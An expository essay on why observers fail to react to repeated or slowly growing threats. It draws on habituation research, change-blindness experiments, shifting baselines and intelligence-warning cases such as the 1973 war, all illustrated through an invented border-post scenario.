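# Habituation, change blindness and shifting baselines in the perception of growing threats

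## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

People and organizations often fail to react to a visible danger that repeats or grows slowly. Psychologists, ecologists, disaster researchers and scholars of military intelligence have each described part of this failure in their own terms, including habituation, change blindness, shifting baselines and the cry-wolf effect. *Recalibration* can serve as a general term for these effects, meaning any process by which an observer comes to treat a repeated or growing stimulus as normal.

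An invented case shows the difficulty. Sentries at a border post watch the army on the other side hold an exercise every month. The first, in January, involves 1,000 soldiers, and each later one is 5 percent larger than the one before. The February exercise has only 50 more soldiers than the January one, which is probably less than the error in the sentries' count. By December of the following year, the exercise has more than 3,000 soldiers. A month later, about 3,200 assemble as usual and then cross the border.

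The attackers in this story hid nothing. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026), whose examples range from Pearl Harbor to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, notes that in many cases real attackers also did not expect to keep the operation hidden.

### Five stages at which warning can fail

Before the border post's warning can do any good, five things have to happen.

1. Someone senses the signal. A sentry sees the troops or a radio operator hears them.
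2. Someone notices a change, in this case that the exercise is larger than earlier ones.
3. Someone judges the change against a standard of normal. Whether 3,000 soldiers is a lot depends on what the officers regard as usual.
4. Someone believes that it means danger. A bigger exercise could also come from a bigger training budget.
5. Someone acts, for instance by calling up reserves.

Disaster researchers divide the process in a similar way. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) starts with whether people receive a warning, heed it and understand it. People then form perceptions of the threat, the available protective measures, and the authorities and others involved before they decide what to do. Some failures happen at the start and can be explained without psychology. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings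 to a population that routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Lindell and Perry also caution that few people go through every step in order. For example, a sufficiently credible source may get people to leave at once without explaining anything.

Their model mostly concerns a cue or message that already stands out, such as a funnel cloud or a siren. A slowly growing danger makes the second and third stages harder, because nobody can see growth by looking at a single month's exercise.

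In a government, different people are also responsible for different stages. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses a four-part chain from the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken: an intelligence service observes or misses the enemy's action, analysts interpret it correctly or incorrectly, decision-makers choose whether to act, and their response helps or doesn't. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, adds the step of passing the warning from one office to the next. Analysts can be right and on time, but an unwilling superior may not pass the warning on, or it may reach a minister who is too busy or distrusts the person giving it. Ikani therefore grades analysis, communication and leaders' receptivity separately, and treats success in each as a matter of degree.

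Scholars disagree about which stage fails most often. Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that the failure usually comes late, when political leaders do not believe the warnings their intelligence services have given them. Lindell and Perry conclude that poor responses to disasters come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. Betts is writing about heads of government, and Lindell and Perry mostly about households, so both claims may be right. Lindell and Perry's conclusion is still a good reason to check what information people had before attributing a poor response to how their minds work.

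A slow response to a warning is, on its own, weak evidence of recalibration. The US National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes a delay between almost every alert and people taking protective action, whatever the hazard, technology or source. People use the time to work out what the message means, whether they believe it and whether it applies to them. They also check with others, as an officer does by telephoning a neighboring post before waking the general.

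### Habituation, change blindness and moving standards

*Habituation* is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to sensory adaptation or fatigue. A sentry might telephone headquarters within minutes of seeing troops in January, but by October only note them in the weekly log. The paper *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* describes sensory adaptation as a loss of sensitivity in the sense organ and motor fatigue as exhaustion of the muscles. A sentry whose eyes have adjusted to the glare of a searchlight has adapted, and one too worn out to reach for the telephone is fatigued. A habituated sentry is rested and sees the troops clearly, but responds less because the sight has been repeated so often.

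The strength of the stimulus can help distinguish habituation from tiredness. The mealworm paper lists, as one of the established features of habituation, that the response declines faster and more markedly when the stimulus is weaker. Tired muscles should show the reverse, since a stronger stimulus usually provokes more effort.

Habituation belongs mainly at the second stage, where the sentry's eyes take in the troops but the troops no longer stand out. This placement is less certain than it looks, because researchers measure habituation by the response, which is the last stage. A sentry who has stopped telephoning may no longer notice the troops, or may notice them each time but no longer believe they matter. Repeated or strong stimulation can also increase the response, which is called *sensitization*, as when a sentry gets jumpier with every exercise.

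*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a large visible change that would be obvious if it happened at once in plain view. It also belongs at the second stage. Simons and Rensink, in *Change blindness* (2005), describe a photograph in which a building gradually disappears over 12 seconds. Many viewers do not see it disappear, but they realize it is missing when they look at the original picture again. Simons and Rensink distinguish seeing a change from working out afterwards that two things differ, because the mind may do these in quite separate ways. The border officers can work out the difference whenever they like by opening the log. The term applies to them only by analogy, because the experiments deal with things in front of the eyes for seconds or minutes, and nobody ever sees the January and December exercises together.

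A *shifting baseline* is a standard of normal that moves with recent experience, so that people underestimate long-run change. This is a failure at the third stage. The idea comes from fisheries. According to Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the untouched state and measure later losses from there. Staff rotation would shift the baseline at the border in the same way. An officer who arrives in the second January finds about 1,800 soldiers exercising and takes that as normal. By December this officer has seen growth of about 70 percent, while a colleague present from the beginning has seen more than 200 percent. The causes Soga and Gaston identify include misremembering the past as well as never having known it, so the colleague's baseline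 can shift too.

*Creeping normality* is the acceptance of a large change because it came in small steps. A shifting baseline can produce it, but it can also occur without one. A commander may keep the full record and know that the exercise has tripled, yet fail at the last stage and do nothing because no monthly increase ever justified an alert.

### Indicators, false alarms and base rates

An *indicator* is an observable event that an analyst expects to see if an attack or other threat is in preparation. For the border post, indicators might include field hospitals, fuel dumps and cancelled leave. Agreeing on a list can be hard. Copple recalls a US military planning session in which officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as an unmistakable indicator of coming war, and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

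A list of warning signs can also be wrong. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, watched Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with air strikes on the enemy's air force. But Egypt had judged that its planes would suffer unacceptable losses, so it planned to begin by sending ground forces over the Bar-Lev Line, Israel's defenses along the Suez Canal.

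Suppose the border officers sound the alarm in March, July and November of the first year, and each time the troops go home. Those are three *false alarms*, or warnings with no event. A warning before the troops finally cross is a *hit*, and silence is a *miss*. The officers were right to keep quiet in the other 21 months of the two years, but people are unlikely to remember that.

A harmless exercise counts as a false alarm only if somebody issued a warning about it. If a post watches 24 harmless exercises and never issues a warning, it has produced no false alarms.

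The *base rate* is how often the threatening event follows signals of a given kind. Over the whole story, one gathering in 25 led to an attack, a base rate of 4 percent. The officers could not have known that figure in time. On the eve of the crossing, their tally was zero attacks in 24 gatherings. That tally was weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if every gathering carried an independent 4 percent risk, 24 harmless ones in a row would still occur about 38 percent of the time.

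### The same signal repeated, and a signal that grows

The border example combines two patterns that people often confuse, one in which the same signal keeps recurring and one in which the signal gets larger.

If the army had sent exactly 1,000 soldiers every month, each harmless exercise would be some evidence that the next one will be harmless too, and an officer who reacted less as the months went by might simply be learning. Habituation is clearly useful in such a case, and biologists have proposed that it keeps animals from wasting time and energy.

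That reasoning is weaker when the gatherings are growing. The last one is larger than any in the log, and the base rate for exercises of 1,000 may not apply to a force of 3,200. Perhaps 3,200 soldiers can hold the crossing, though 1,000 never could have. To see this, the officers need to compare gatherings across many months. Habituation studies do not ordinarily test that kind of comparison, but change blindness, shifting baselines and creeping normality are relevant to it.

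The two patterns do occur together, and repetition can then make growth look innocent. Egypt used this against Israel. From the late 1960s, by Copple's account, it held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal that simulated an invasion, partly so that Israeli analysts would expect a surge of troops each year. About a week before the war of October 1973, it announced that it was mobilizing four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and it also made public that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Israel's senior commanders did not realize until October 5, the day before the war began, that this was not an exercise. By then, additional infantry brigades and munitions were already on their way to the canal.

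### Five explanations and where they part

There are five main explanations for failures of this kind.

- Responses weaken with repetition, so that a familiar signal no longer prompts attention or action.
- The change goes unnoticed, because each step is too small or too slow to draw attention.
- The standard of normal moves along with the signal, so that observers compare today's level with a recent one and find little difference.
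- Observers reasonably come to distrust warnings after a series of false alarms.
- Observers already hold a belief about the adversary or the situation, and explain each warning in a way that fits it.

One case can fit several of these explanations. Israeli analysts in 1973 had seen the exercises before, which fits the first explanation. They also had what Copple describes as an informal checklist, "the Concept", according to which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt, and this fits the last explanation. The history alone does not show whether the analysts would still have dismissed the October build-up if they had not seen the earlier exercises, or if they had not held the Concept.

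Choosing between the explanations requires finding cases where they predict different results. An officer who fails to report the December exercise may have become less able to tell danger from routine, or may tell them apart as well as ever but want more proof before reporting. Psychologists measure the two separately, as *sensitivity* (d′) and *criterion*. Unnoticed change implies lower sensitivity, distrust after false alarms implies a stricter criterion, and the other three explanations could involve either. The distinction matters in practice because a commander can order a cautious officer to report sooner and accept more false alarms, but the same order to an officer who cannot tell danger from routine would mostly add uninformative reports.

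A second post could help show whether gradualness itself matters. Its officers see 1,000 soldiers every month for 23 months and then 3,000 in the last. If slow growth keeps officers from reacting, those at the second post should sound the alarm far more often than those at the first. If the cause is a fixed belief that the neighbor will never attack, both groups may explain the 3,000 away. The comparison is imperfect, because a sudden tripling may be better evidence of an attack than a slow one, and officers who reacted more strongly to it could be reasoning well.

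The *cry-wolf effect* is a weaker response to warnings because earlier warnings proved false. A fair test of whether false alarms have this effect would compare two posts that have watched identical exercises, one with three earlier false alarms and one with none. If repetition alone dulls people, both posts should react the same way to a new warning. If false alarms weaken the response, the post that had them should react less strongly.

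## Habituation to repeated signals

Repetition alone may be enough to make the sentries stop reacting, even if nobody has issued a false alarm or held a mistaken belief about the neighboring army. One reason to take this explanation seriously is that researchers have found habituation in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*). The same paper argues that people who ignore a familiar warning are not being willfully careless, because the brain's response fades automatically.

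Habituation is such a general explanation that it could be used to account for any failure to react. To prevent that, researchers check whether a weakening response has the listed features of habituation. Thompson and Spencer listed nine in 1966. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) substantially changed only a few of them and added a tenth, on long-term habituation. The table below is based on the shortened list of all ten in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) and applies each feature to an army that sends the same 1,000 soldiers to the border every month.

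| Feature of habituation | Prediction for the border post |
|---|---|
| The response declines with repetition, then levels off | Reports get slower and shorter over the first few exercises, then change little |
| It partly recovers if the stimulus stops for a while (spontaneous recovery) | If the army skips the summer, the September exercise gets a telephone call again |
| After each recovery, it declines faster | Following a second summer break, the sentries go back to log entries sooner than they did after the first |
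| More frequent stimuli produce faster decline and faster recovery | Weekly exercises dull the sentries sooner than monthly ones, but the effect also wears off sooner |
| Weaker stimuli produce faster decline, and very strong ones may produce none | Sentries lose interest in distant trucks sooner than in live artillery fire |
| Repetition still has effects after the response levels off | Sentries who have stopped reacting take longer to recover if the exercises then continue for another year |
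| The decline is partly specific to the stimulus | Sentries ignore the usual daytime exercise but telephone about one held at night with bridging equipment |
| A different stimulus restores the response to the old one (dishabituation) | If the barracks catch fire in the morning, an ordinary exercise that afternoon gets a telephone call |
| Dishabituation weakens when the same interruption recurs | The third barracks fire has less effect than the first |
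| Some of the decline can last for hours, days or weeks (long-term habituation) | Sentries are still less responsive when the next exercise begins |

Most of the decline in the sentries' response should come in the first few exercises. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a teaching summary of the 1966 list, describes the decline as usually a negative exponential, which means that each repetition removes a fixed share of the remaining response. If that share were 30 percent, the sentries' response to the fifth exercise would be about 24 percent (0.7⁴) as strong as their response to the first. In the version of the story where the exercise grows by 5 percent a month, the fifth one has only about 1,200 soldiers, so the sentries would have lost most of their interest before the exercise had grown much.

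Dishabituation helps show that the response has not simply worn out. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat that turns its head toward a ringing bell, but does so less and less as the ringing repeats. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn toward the bell again. The bell still produces the same electrical activity in the early part of the cat's auditory system, so the cat did not stop turning because its hearing had dulled.

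The month between exercises is a problem for this explanation. The studies of computer warnings described below found that spontaneous recovery can begin within a day, so 30 quiet days might restore much of the sentries' alarm. But habituation tends to develop more slowly and last longer when the gaps between signals are longer. The sentries may also get far more than one signal a month, because a single exercise could involve a week of convoys and radio traffic.

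The growth of the exercises is also a difficulty for this explanation, because a stronger stimulus should be harder to get used to. An exercise that triples in size should therefore work against habituation. The explanation still holds if each exercise is similar enough to the one before for the sentries' indifference to carry over. The ten features do not specify how large a step can be before that stops happening. Experiments on animals' startle at gradually louder noises test this more directly.

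### How repetition weakens a response

The Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed that the brain compares incoming stimuli with a stored model of earlier ones. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) describe the process in *Context-Specific Habituation*. A new event matches no stored model, so the animal turns toward it and pays attention, which is known as the orienting response. The brain records the event's features and checks the event against that record when it recurs. The closer the match, the more the brain suppresses the orienting response, and a mismatch brings the response back.

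A sentry's model of the exercise might include the usual road, the usual number of tents and the usual week of the month. Troops arriving at two in the morning would not match the model, and in principle a month without troops would not match it either. An extra 50 soldiers probably would match. If the model is then updated to include the slightly larger exercise, the next 50 will match as well.

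Groves and Thompson's 1970 dual-process theory started from recordings in cats' spinal cords that had been surgically disconnected from the brain. Some nerve cells responded less with each repetition of a stimulus, while others responded more at first and only later declined. Groves and Thompson concluded that a stimulus acts on two systems. The direct path from stimulus to response habituates. The second system sets the animal's general level of arousal, which a stimulus can raise, producing sensitization. The animal's response combines the two effects.

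Some invented numbers show how this would explain dishabituation. Suppose repetition has cut a sentry's reaction to the exercise from 10 to 3, and a nearby explosion then adds 5 points of general arousal. The sentry now reacts to an ordinary exercise at a strength of 8. The habituation is still there underneath, and the reaction falls back to 3 when the arousal passes. While it lasts, the sentry should also be jumpier about deer and delivery vans. On Sokolov's theory, by contrast, a change in the exercise draws attention to the exercise itself. (The papers on computer warnings attribute the comparison with a stored model to dual-process theory, but Dissegna and colleagues credit it to Sokolov.)

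Neither theory, in its original form, predicts that habituation depends on where it happened, but a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner does. In his model, the surroundings become linked in memory with the repeated stimulus, so seeing them again prepares the brain for the stimulus and the response stays weak. Some human evidence supports this. Turatto, Bonetti and Pascucci gave people a visual task on a screen where a distracting flash kept appearing, until it no longer captured their attention. The next day, one group did the task without the flash and a second group stayed away. When the flash returned on the third day, it distracted the first group, while the second group was still habituated. If the same holds at the border, a sentry who spends the summer watching an empty field should be more alarmed by the September exercise than one who spends it on leave. However, Dissegna and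 colleagues call the human evidence scant, and two studies that measured skin conductance found no effect of changing the surroundings.

They also describe a newer account, by Hall and Rodriguez, in which a stimulus loses its effect because nothing follows it. This is close to learning that the stimulus is harmless, which blurs the line between habituation and reasonable inference. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, found a similar process without explicit warnings. Some participants became less afraid as they learned concrete facts about the threats and protected themselves more precisely, which the study calls adaptive habituation. Others relaxed only because a long time had passed without visible harm, which it calls erosive habituation. The lack of visible harm was poor evidence of safety, because a digital trace could have no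 consequence until somebody inspected the device.

### Strong and harmful stimuli

A theory of habituation is hard to apply to threats because animals do not reliably get used to being hurt. According to the list of ten features, very intense stimuli may produce no observable decline in response. *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, a set of veterinary guidelines, recommends getting animals used to harmless procedures such as listening to the chest, but advises that they will not habituate to extreme treatments. This makes sense, since an animal that ignores a bite may die. In dual-process theory, a painful or violent stimulus can raise arousal by more than repetition weakens the direct response.

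This limits the analogy with military threats. If the neighboring army shelled the post once a month, the sentries might well become more fearful each time. The exercises are different because they don't hurt the sentries. A column of trucks several miles away is a faint stimulus whatever it means, and it looks the same whether the trucks are going to an exercise or to a war.

A brain-imaging study suggests that a signal's dangerous meaning does not by itself prevent habituation. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, each six times, while a scanner tracked blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of neural activity. Another 20 ordinary screens appeared only once, to check that participants were not just getting tired. The warnings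 produced a stronger response than the ordinary screens in some regions, including the anterior insula, which other research links to anticipating bad events. But in those regions the response to both kinds of image declined with repetition at a similar rate. Activity rose in two areas at the back of the brain, which Kirwan and colleagues interpreted as a possible sign of mind-wandering. The participants had no reason to fear a picture of a virus warning on someone else's computer, so the study is better evidence about responses to symbols of danger, a category that includes intelligence reports, than about responses to danger itself.

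### Security warnings on computers

Research on computer security warnings is probably the habituation research closest to the problem of military warning, because the user sees a message about a possible attack, has seen many like it, and has to decide whether to act. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at such warnings. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reproduces their abstract, which reports a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centers after only the second exposure.

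That experiment took place in a single session, so it could not show whether the effect lasts. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 15 people over five days, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes simultaneously. The 2017 paper reports the same 15 people, so neither independently confirms the other. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings were. Forty of the warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty of these always looked the same, and the other 20 changed each time, by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or zooming. New software screens, shown once each, helped separate habituation from fatigue.

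Attention declined both within each day and over the week. The average number of fixations, or times the eyes came to rest on an image, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about a quarter of a fixation each time a warning was repeated, and it rose by a little over a third of a fixation overnight. People also habituated to the changing warnings, but more slowly.

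There is less evidence that recovery weakens from one day to the next. Vance and colleagues count the eye-tracking data as support, but their test statistic of 2.64 is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level. Neither the brain scans nor the field experiment that followed showed a significant effect.

In the field experiment, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these four rules before they could start. They saw fewer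 than five permission messages a day on average, far fewer than in the scanner experiment.

At the start, both groups of students refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76 percent. In the statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7 percent for the unchanging design and about 1.2 percent for the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, although that estimate is imprecise. Changing the warnings' appearance did not strengthen this recovery.

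The students had shown that they knew the rules, so ignorance is not a good explanation for the decline. A cry-wolf effect might explain it, since nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app and students may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that the group with changing warnings had the same harmless experience. That is a good argument against a cry-wolf effect as the cause of the 21-point difference between the groups at the end. It does not explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing, which could come from distrust, boredom or slower habituation.

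People can also miss new content when it appears in a familiar format. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarize, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. When the researchers later varied how often people saw the box, more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed to about a third. The equivalent at the border would be a monthly report with the same layout as always, in which one line now mentions field hospitals.

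*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) proposes that people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen, because software interrupts them all day with trivial notifications that look much like security warnings. Its two field experiments and one brain-imaging study show that indifference to notifications carries over to warnings, but less so when the warnings look different or require a different kind of action. By the same logic, guards at a border post who receive 40 routine messages a day in the same format as threat reports might come to ignore the threat reports, even if those were rare.

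Three weeks is short compared with two years of exercises. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested messages that alert people to risks while they use AI chatbots, recommends limiting redundant warnings. It says that only longer field trials can establish whether such measures keep people's attention once the novelty wears off.

### From a reflex to a committee

The obvious objection is that a committee's judgment differs from a reflex in one animal. Groves and Thompson's cats had no working connection between the spinal cord and the brain. The students with their phones were also individuals, responding within moments to something in front of them. A committee that assesses threats reads reports written by other people, argues about them and can look up what it decided last year. If it spends less time on each exercise, the reason may be a crowded agenda or a sound inference that exercises are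 usually harmless.

This objection is right about the committee but weaker for the people who report to it. Sentries and duty officers see much the same thing again and again, and if they stop reporting it, the committee has nothing to discuss. The ten features also describe behavior, so an investigator can look for them in an organization's records without assuming that organizations have anything like a nervous system. Finding them would not prove that the cause is the same. For example, a headquarters might seem to recover its alertness after a quiet summer only because half its staff are new.

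The simplest measure would be the time between a sighting and its report. With a few years of logs, an investigator could check whether that time lengthens as exercises are repeated, shortens after a pause, lengthens faster each time the exercises resume, and depends on how often they take place. But officers who reason well might produce some of these patterns too. If an army resumes its exercises after stopping for three months, the break in routine is a good reason to pay attention. A better test would use a pause unrelated to the army's plans, such as one caused by a flood that closed the road.

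Dishabituation would be more informative because a barracks fire has no bearing on the neighbor's intentions. If officers report the next ordinary exercise faster because of the fire, better inference about the neighbor cannot be the reason. Stimulus specificity could also be tested by changing a report's layout but not its content. Intensity is harder to test because a bigger exercise is both a stronger stimulus and better evidence of an attack. Long-term habituation, and the effects of repetition after the response has leveled off, could be tested only where the same people stay in their posts for many months.

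A controlled experiment could compare officers who have read a similar report every month for a year with officers who are reading their first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people repeatedly receive advice from an algorithm. It defines the total effect of the advice at time *t* as $\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the immediate effect and $\Delta_t$ is what earlier exposure adds or takes away. The paper calls $\Delta_t$ the habituation effect, but this is broader than habituation in psychology because it includes anything people learn from repeated exposure. For example, they may learn to follow the algorithm more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The border experiment would therefore need to include some reports of real preparations for an attack,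 to test whether the experienced officers had become less responsive to all reports or only to reports of harmless activity.

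## Change blindness and slow visual change

A habituated sentry has noticed the exercises and stopped reacting to them. Sentries may also fail to react because they never notice the exercises growing, and so never have to decide what the growth means. Most of the evidence for this second explanation comes from experiments in which people look at pictures on a screen for less than a minute.

### Why a blank screen hides a change

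A sudden change in part of a scene produces a brief motion signal that draws attention to that spot. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) tested what happens when that signal is masked. Their flicker method alternates two versions of a photograph that differ in one respect, such as the color of an object or the position of a railing. Each version appears twice in a row, for 240 milliseconds each time, and a blank gray screen follows every showing for 80 milliseconds. The blank makes the whole picture flash, so the signal from the altered object no longer stands out and viewers have to search the picture piece by piece. They must also describe the change once they find it, so a lucky guess does not count.

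Without the blanks, viewers found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average. With the blanks, they took 4.7 seconds if people tended to mention the altered object when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds if nobody mentioned it. For some pictures the search took more than 50 seconds. The objects that nobody mentioned were not harder to see. Their altered areas were on average more than 20 percent larger than those of the other objects, and viewers found the changes quickly if a word or two named the object beforehand.

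Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see a change only in something they are attending to, and that each new view overwrites their memory of everything else. In *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (2000) tested whether viewers had instead had too little time to take in the original picture. Viewers who studied it for eight seconds before the flickering began were no faster at spotting the change.

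However, attention is not always enough to notice a change. Simons and Levin (1998), in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, had an experimenter start a conversation with a pedestrian. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind the door. About half the pedestrians did not notice, although they were presumably paying attention to the person they were talking to. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness: Theory and Consequences*, infer from such cases that noticing a change requires keeping a record of how something looked before and comparing it with how it looks now.

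The field at the border stands empty for weeks between exercises. This gap works like the blank screen between images in a change blindness experiment, because the sentries have to remember how large the last exercise was.

### Changes that fade in slowly

In all the demonstrations of change blindness published up to 2000, something disrupted the view or distracted the viewer at the moment of the change. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, removed the disruption by using 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved into another. In one film, a chimney slowly faded from a roof. Viewers knew what kind of change to look for, watched the whole film, and then clicked where they thought something had changed.

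For comparison, other people saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a quarter-second blank, then the second picture. Another group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what the researchers would alter. The table shows the share of changes each group located.

| Type of change | Instant swap | 12-second fade | Swap across a blank screen | Guess from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
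| An object appears or disappears | 97% | 64.3% | 57.4% | 16.1% |
| An object changes color | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

The changes were easy to find when they happened all at once. When they took 12 seconds, viewers missed about a third of the object changes and more than two-thirds of the color changes, even while searching for them.

For objects, the fade's seven-point advantage over the blank screen was not statistically significant, and the groups had only 11 and 13 people. The fade may also have helped viewers, because a half-faded chimney is transparent and looks odd. Color changes have no such giveaway, and on these viewers did worse with the fade than with the blank screen, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). One possible reason is that a viewer who glances at the same spot twice during a fade sees only part of the change, while a viewer who glances at it before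 and after a blank screen sees all of it.

Guessing inflated the detection rates. If viewers who missed a fading color guessed as well as the guessing group did, they saw about 14 percent of the color changes, since (31 − 20)/(100 − 20) ≈ 0.14. The same correction gives about 57 percent for fading objects.

Viewers were not reliably better at finding changes that covered more of the picture. The altered areas ranged from less than 1 percent to about 12 percent of the picture, so people might still notice a much larger change. But the result is a reason not to assume that the sentries must have noticed the exercise growing just because it tripled.

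The slow changes were visible to anyone attending to the right part of the picture. Simons and colleagues speculate that viewers expected any visible change to catch their eye and so did not try to memorize the picture. People who knew that a blank was coming also knew that they would have to remember what came before it. One participant in a pilot study decided on her own, partway through, to study each picture at the start, close her eyes until the film ended, and then look for a difference.

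People also often miss gradual changes in things that matter to them, such as human faces. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change Blindness to Gradual Changes in Facial Expressions*, used photographs of three actors and changed one actor's expression between neutral and emotional over 12 seconds. Only 15 percent of viewers noticed within a single trial, although they had been told to look for a gradual change. When the expression changed suddenly, viewers identified 84 percent of the changes.

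Viewers did notice expressions more often than color changes in the same scenes, so the importance of faces helped somewhat. Across both kinds of change, they succeeded about three times as often with a blank screen as with a fade. This gap is much clearer than the one in the earlier color experiment and makes that borderline result more believable. Viewers also tended to do better on later trials, but the difference was not statistically significant.

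### What viewers remember of the earlier scene

Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, rotated the view of a scene one degree at a time. Participants often accepted a clearly different view as a continuation of the original. But people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed when the scene returned to the original view in a single step. Their memory of the scene had updated without their being aware of the change. A sentry whose memory worked this way might miss the gradual growth to 3,000 soldiers but be surprised if only 1,000 turned up the next month.

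*Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) examined what viewers retain of a scene's earlier state. In one experiment, 417 people watched a 20-second video in which a large central area, such as the floor of a room, changed color over 16 seconds. At least 96.6 percent missed the change. The researchers then covered the picture and showed another version for comparison.

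When the cover was plain gray, which leaves very brief visual memories intact, people were more likely to accept the final color as the one they had just seen than to accept the starting color. When the cover was a busy cartoon, which wipes out those memories, they accepted the two colors about equally often. They were less likely to accept a completely different color, so they were not just guessing. The lasting memory seems to have been something like "yellow or orange", too vague to reveal a change from yellow to orange even if the viewer stops to compare.

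Viewers may also misperceive what is in front of them because of serial dependence, a bias that makes a thing look more like similar things seen recently. *Serial Dependence*, an article in the journal *eLife*, gives the example of a green object that looks teal to someone who has just seen a similar blue one.

Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, showed people a 30-second film of a face gradually aging and then asked them to judge the age of the final face. They put it at 20.2 years on average, while people who saw the same face without the film put it at 25.5. When the film ran from old to young, people judged the young face to be about five years older than others did. The effect persisted when 15 seconds passed between the film and the question. The images had visual noise added, and the bias was weaker with clear images.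 It was also weaker when the face aged in a few jumps, which suggests that smooth change itself contributes to the illusion.

In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) tested whether this bias could hide a change while it is happening. In one experiment, about 200 people each watched a cartoon couch slowly change color for up to 40 seconds. They were then asked for its color while it was still on the screen. Of these viewers, 78.3 percent did not notice the change. The colors they chose were closer to the couch's earlier colors than to its current one, and the error grew as the couch's color moved further from its starting point.

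The growing error counts against the idea that perception lags by a fixed few seconds. It is also hard to reconcile with Hollingworth and Henderson's view that memory is updated as the scene changes, which would predict small errors throughout. In another experiment, the couch abruptly turned into a boat of the same color when the question appeared, and the average error fell from 18 degrees of hue to less than 6. People could apparently judge the color fairly well as long as they were not judging it as the color of the same couch.

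Frey and Whitney present serial dependence as one possible cause of slow change blindness. They argue that their viewers, who knew a question was coming, were paying attention, and that attention may even strengthen the bias. That argument seems to conflict with the earlier finding that slow changes were visible to anyone attending to the right place. Perhaps looking at a couch is different from checking it for changes. But checking may not remove the bias completely, because 12 people who did repeated trials in the laboratory, and so knew the color could change, still showed some of it.

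### From a screen to an intelligence agency

These experiments apply most directly to a person watching a screen, such as a sentry following a camera feed as trucks gather overnight, or one of the Israeli lookouts who monitored the Gaza border before October 7, 2023. They apply much less well to an intelligence agency. In the couch experiments, people's answers matched colors from less than half a minute earlier, so this kind of serial dependence cannot make an exercise in December look like one from the previous January.

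Analysts also have a different task. Rensink (2002), in *Change Detection*, distinguishes between seeing a change happen, realizing that something has changed since one last looked, and comparing two things for differences. An officer who returns from leave to find the camp larger might do the second. An analyst with two dated reports only needs to compare them, which does not require watching the border. Experiments on gradual change in ethical and statistical judgment are closer to that work than experiments with fading chimneys.

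Written records also get around the vague memories that Frey and colleagues found. An officer relying on memory may recall the number of soldiers only as "a thousand or two", while a log entry of 1,000 is unchanged a year later. But Simons and Ambinder point out that people could miss a change even with a perfect memory of the earlier scene, because they might never compare it with the present one. Similarly, a log helps an officer notice growth of about 80 percent only if the officer opens it and compares an exercise with the one a year earlier, not just with the previous month's.

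Overconfidence makes people less likely to do the comparison. People greatly overestimate their ability to notice changes, and Simons and Ambinder warn that this could have serious consequences for someone monitoring a warning display. An officer who expects any important growth to be obvious has little reason to schedule a yearly review. Expertise may help with some changes, as people who know American football are better than novices at spotting meaningful changes in pictures of it. An experienced officer might notice the first bridging equipment at the border but still miss a gradual increase in ordinary trucks.

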